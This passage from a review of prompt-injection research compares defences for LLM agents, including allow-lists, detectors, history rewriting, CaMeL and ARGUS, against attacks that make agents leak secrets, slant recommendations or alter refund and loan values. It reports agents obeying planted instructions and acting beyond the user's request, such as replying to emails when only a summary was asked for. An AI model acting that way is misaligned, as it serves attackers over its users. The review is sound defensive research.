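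SecAlign worked on a plain injection of the kind it was trained to resist. The ordinary model obeyed the injection in all 20 trials, and SecAlign obeyed it in none. But its developers trained it on text tasks, and its 32.5% leak rate shows that the training did not carry over to an agent guarding a secret. The rates also depend on the surrounding software. The undefended agent leaked in 62.5% of trials in Rahman and Kim's earlier test, which ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B in a different harness.

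### Why the constraints scored zero

The zeros follow largely from the design. An allow-list refuses exactly the calls that counted as leaks, and the reader in a planner/reader split never has the secret. Testing either defence could reveal a programming mistake, but not how persuasive a page would have to be to succeed, because persuasion makes no difference.

How much these defences reduce an agent's usefulness is less certain. The planner/reader split's 90% utility figure comes from the ten runs mentioned earlier, in which a summary counted as useful if it named the main people or things on the page, even if it got the facts wrong.

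The task also suited constraints unusually well. The agent made one decision and stopped, so it never had to recover from a refused action. Summarising a page never requires a secret, so blocking the secret did not interfere with the task. Rahman and Kim point out that a task in which the agent must send a password to one company but not to another would be a harder and more realistic test.

### Better instructions and a separate detector

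One rewording of the agent's own policy also stopped the leaks. GPT-4o leaked the secret in 31.9% of trials under the standard policy. The new policy listed several specific ways of passing the secret on and forbade disclosure "in any form", and GPT-4o leaked nothing in 120 trials under it. When the researchers kept the list but removed the catch-all phrase, the leak rate rose to 48.8%.

The list alone was no better than the standard policy, and it is unclear whether it was worse, because another run under the standard policy had produced a rate of 40%. The protection therefore depended on three words. The researchers could not establish whether those words would cover new kinds of attack, because the new attack pages they tried failed even under the standard policy. They also could not measure whether such a broad rule would block honest work, because the secret had no honest use in the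 task.

A separate detector also did well. The researchers asked GPT-4o-mini only whether a page contained an instruction to disclose or pass on a secret. It flagged the reworded pages in all 80 trials and raised no false alarms on clean ones. As an agent, the same model had leaked the secret in 62.5% of trials on the reworded pages, but it could evidently recognise the attack when that was its only task and the prompt described what to look for. The researchers treat the 100% detection rate as an upper bound because they wrote the prompt for this particular attack. The filters on outgoing data described earlier were less dependable because attackers could evade them.

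Nguyen and colleagues also found that instructions can help against forbidden actions, such as uploading a private key. They tested defences on tasks where agents had proved especially vulnerable. Explicit warnings about planted instructions cut the average attack success rate of five models from 58.2% to 14.3%. Labelling each piece of outside text with its source cut it by 32.5 percentage points, and two ready-made safety classifiers left it at about 44%. The warnings' effect on task completion varied widely, raising the rate by 42.4 points for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and lowering it by 16.9 points for Gemma 3 12B.

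These warnings worked much better than the one that Bernstein and colleagues gave models reading altered code. Spotting a stray instruction to upload a key is probably easier than tracing a subtle change in a program. One attack in seven still succeeded, even though the attackers had not adapted their texts to the warnings.

### Defences against a slanted plan

Zang and colleagues tested defences against their own attack, which they had designed to survive an agent's first round of feedback. Across the four agent designs with no added defence, the attack succeeded in about 77% of cases when the attacker could query the agent in advance and 72% when they could not. The harm in these tests was a wrong recommendation, such as advising a bank to approve a loan it should refuse.

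A warning in the agent's instructions made almost no difference. The researchers added the warning to two of their agent designs and ran both on five models. On average, it lowered attack success from 78% to 74% when the attacker could query the agent, and raised it from 71% to 72% when the attacker could not. The warning mentioned misleading claims and biased framing, but the only response it prescribed was to ignore instructions in outside material, and this attack contains no instructions.

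They then tried six existing defences. Two filtered suspicious text, two altered it, and two worked at the level of the whole system. CaMeL, one of the last two, did best, but attacks against it still succeeded in 53% of cases with advance queries and 49% without.

CaMeL's lead was small. The defences that altered or rewrote the text reduced attack success to 59–63% with advance queries and 51–61% without, so the best of them was only 6 and 2 points behind CaMeL, respectively. Results in the main experiments typically varied by about 6 points between repeated runs, so this lead is weak evidence that CaMeL beats rewriting. The figures are still good evidence that none of the six defences solved the problem.

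### Removing old plans from the record

In the researchers' own defence, a second model, GLM-5.1, rewrites the record of earlier rounds that the agent reads before each new round. It keeps the completed steps, the tool calls and the evidence they returned, and removes recommendations, reasons and plans. The attacker's document stays in the input. The table shows the results for two designs running on GPT-5.1.

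| Agent design | Attacker could query the agent | Attack success, full record | Attack success, rewritten record | Slants corrected in first round, full record | Slants corrected in first round, rewritten record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | Yes | 78% | 33% | 20% | 49% |
| ReAct | No | 74% | 26% | 24% | 61% |
| Reflexion | Yes | 82% | 35% | 16% | 46% |
| Reflexion | No | 73% | 28% | 24% | 58% |

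Attack success fell by 45 to 48 points but remained well above the 6–7% rate at which these agents reached the same wrong conclusion without an attack. The drop is good evidence that old plans help a slant persist, and it fits the researchers' earlier finding that neutralising the history weakened attacks.

The defence's drawbacks are harder to judge because Zang and colleagues report no figures for time, computing use or utility. The defence needs an extra model call before every new round, which means about three extra calls on a typical task of four rounds. Utility could suffer because an agent may sometimes need its earlier reasons, for example to remember why it rejected a supplier. The model that rewrites the record also reads text shaped by the attacker, so it might be misled too. The researchers did not design a new attack to get around the defence, such as one that relied more on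 the document and less on the agent's first plan.

This defence is closer to redaction than to an action constraint, because it removes misleading text and leaves the agent free to recommend anything. It let through 28–35% of attacks on Reflexion, while CaMeL let through about half. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that changing what the agent reads can improve its judgement more than restricting what it does.

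### Forbidden actions and wrong decisions

One of Zang and colleagues' tasks shows the difference. A bank's agent must decide whether to approve a loan directly. The applicant is a freelancer with a mortgage, and his debts take up 55% of his income. If an attacker tries to make the agent send the applicant's file to a stranger, an allow-list blocks the message whatever the agent believes, because the bank never wants its agent to write to that address.

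Now suppose the applicant is the attacker and wants the loan. The agent calls the same approval tool, for the same person and in the same format, whether the approval is right or wrong, so a rule about tools or destinations can't distinguish the two. Tracking the source of each value doesn't distinguish them either, because a correct approval also depends on documents the applicant supplied.

The two studies differ in too many other ways to prove this explanation. Rahman and Kim used a small model, pages written by hand and a single decision. Zang and colleagues used larger models, several rounds of planning and an attack refined by automated testing. Their agents also ended with a recommendation, which gave CaMeL little to block, and Zang and colleagues give no details of how they adapted CaMeL to such agents. A fairer test would keep the agent and tools the same and make the harm a wrong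 value in an action the user had asked for.

### Wrong values in permitted actions

*ARGUS* (Weng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a variant of the bill-payment attack mentioned earlier, in which the attacker adds a request for a second payment to a genuine electricity bill. A list of permitted tools allows both payments. The paper's defence, also called ARGUS, checks whether the text it considers trustworthy is enough to justify each action. It reduced the attack success rate from 28.8% to 3.8% on the paper's own benchmark, and the agent completed 87.5% of its tasks when there was no attack.

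*Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a direct test. The researchers, most of them at Amazon, wrote 90 cases in which the attacker tampers with a decision the task already requires. In one, a buyer's evidence supports a refund of $1,074.99, but the order record allows only $899.99. The user's request always names the record or procedure that settles the question, so the agent can find the right answer. The table shows averages for five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GLM-5.

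| Defence | Attack success | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.0% | 95.3% |
| Marking outside text | 15.6% | 98.7% |
| Repeating the user's request after each tool result | 10.4% | 98.5% |
| DRIFT, removing suspicious text only | 6.6% | 98.0% |
| DRIFT, removing text and checking actions | 7.0% | 88.9% |
| Progent, rules for each tool call | 15.4% | 74.9% |
| ARGUS | 9.8% | 78.9% |
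| CaMeL | 1.3% | 13.3% |

The results for Progent and DRIFT support the explanation. Progent's rules barely reduced attack success, and adding action checks to DRIFT's text removal brought no further reduction. Under these two defences, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted 173 harmful calls, and the checks blocked 11 of them. All 11 blocks came from rules about the values in a call, such as an amount, rather than rules about which tools the agent could use.

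Removing suspicious text did better, but it missed many false claims. It cut the success rate from 15.0% to 2.4% for texts that simply stated the outcome the attacker wanted, and only from 18.6% to 12.1% for false statements about the facts of the case.

CaMeL stopped nearly all of these attacks, which seems to contradict the explanation, but much of this apparent security may come from the agent completing few tasks of any kind. If attacks fell in proportion to completed tasks, their success rate would be 17.0% × 13.3 ÷ 95.3 ≈ 2.4%, not far above the 1.3% observed. The researchers' policies for CaMeL can still prevent a wrong refund without judging whether the buyer is honest, because they accept an amount or a recipient only from a trusted field, such as the order record.

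Zhang and colleagues adapted the published defences to their own agent, ran each case once and did not let attackers adjust to a defence. Their figures may therefore understate how well some defences work and overstate how well others do. However, *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) reports a similar pattern on another benchmark, where defences that check actions stopped attacks that broke a stated boundary but failed against attacks on the agent's reasoning.

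### When a rule can settle the decision

The refund case shows that a wrong decision can become a forbidden action. If the bank's policy rules out direct approval for anyone whose debts exceed 50% of income, software can enforce that limit and block the freelancer's direct approval. The software must take the debt figure from a source the applicant can't edit. No such threshold settles whether a freelancer's income is secure enough, so a person or a model still has to judge that.

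In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) argue that no fixed rule can avoid this problem entirely. Suppose an email asks for a travel refund and says the head of department has approved it. A rule that ignores such claims will block genuine approvals, and a rule that accepts them will let through false ones. Their argument is informal, and it assumes the agent can't check the claim when it has to act. If a company records approvals in its own system, the software can check there instead of trusting the email, just as it can use an order record to decide whether to refund an order.

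Training the model did not solve the problem in the researchers' tests either. They gave agents emails that asked for a reply, when the user had asked only for a summary. Llama 3.3 70B replied to 54.0% of the emails that claimed prior authorisation, and a version with SecAlign training replied to 88.2%. The trained version also replied more often to emails without this claim (85.1% against 49.8%), so it was more willing to act in general. The researchers suggest that its training had taught it to resist the usual patterns of injected text, which these emails did not contain.

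Constraints can still help when a person or a model must make the final judgement. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) argues that a well-designed system can reduce an open-ended decision to a narrow question with structured inputs. In the loan case, software could enforce the debt limit, then give a reviewer the bank's own evidence and a single question, whether the income is secure. The reviewer could still get the answer wrong, but the applicant's documents could influence only that answer.
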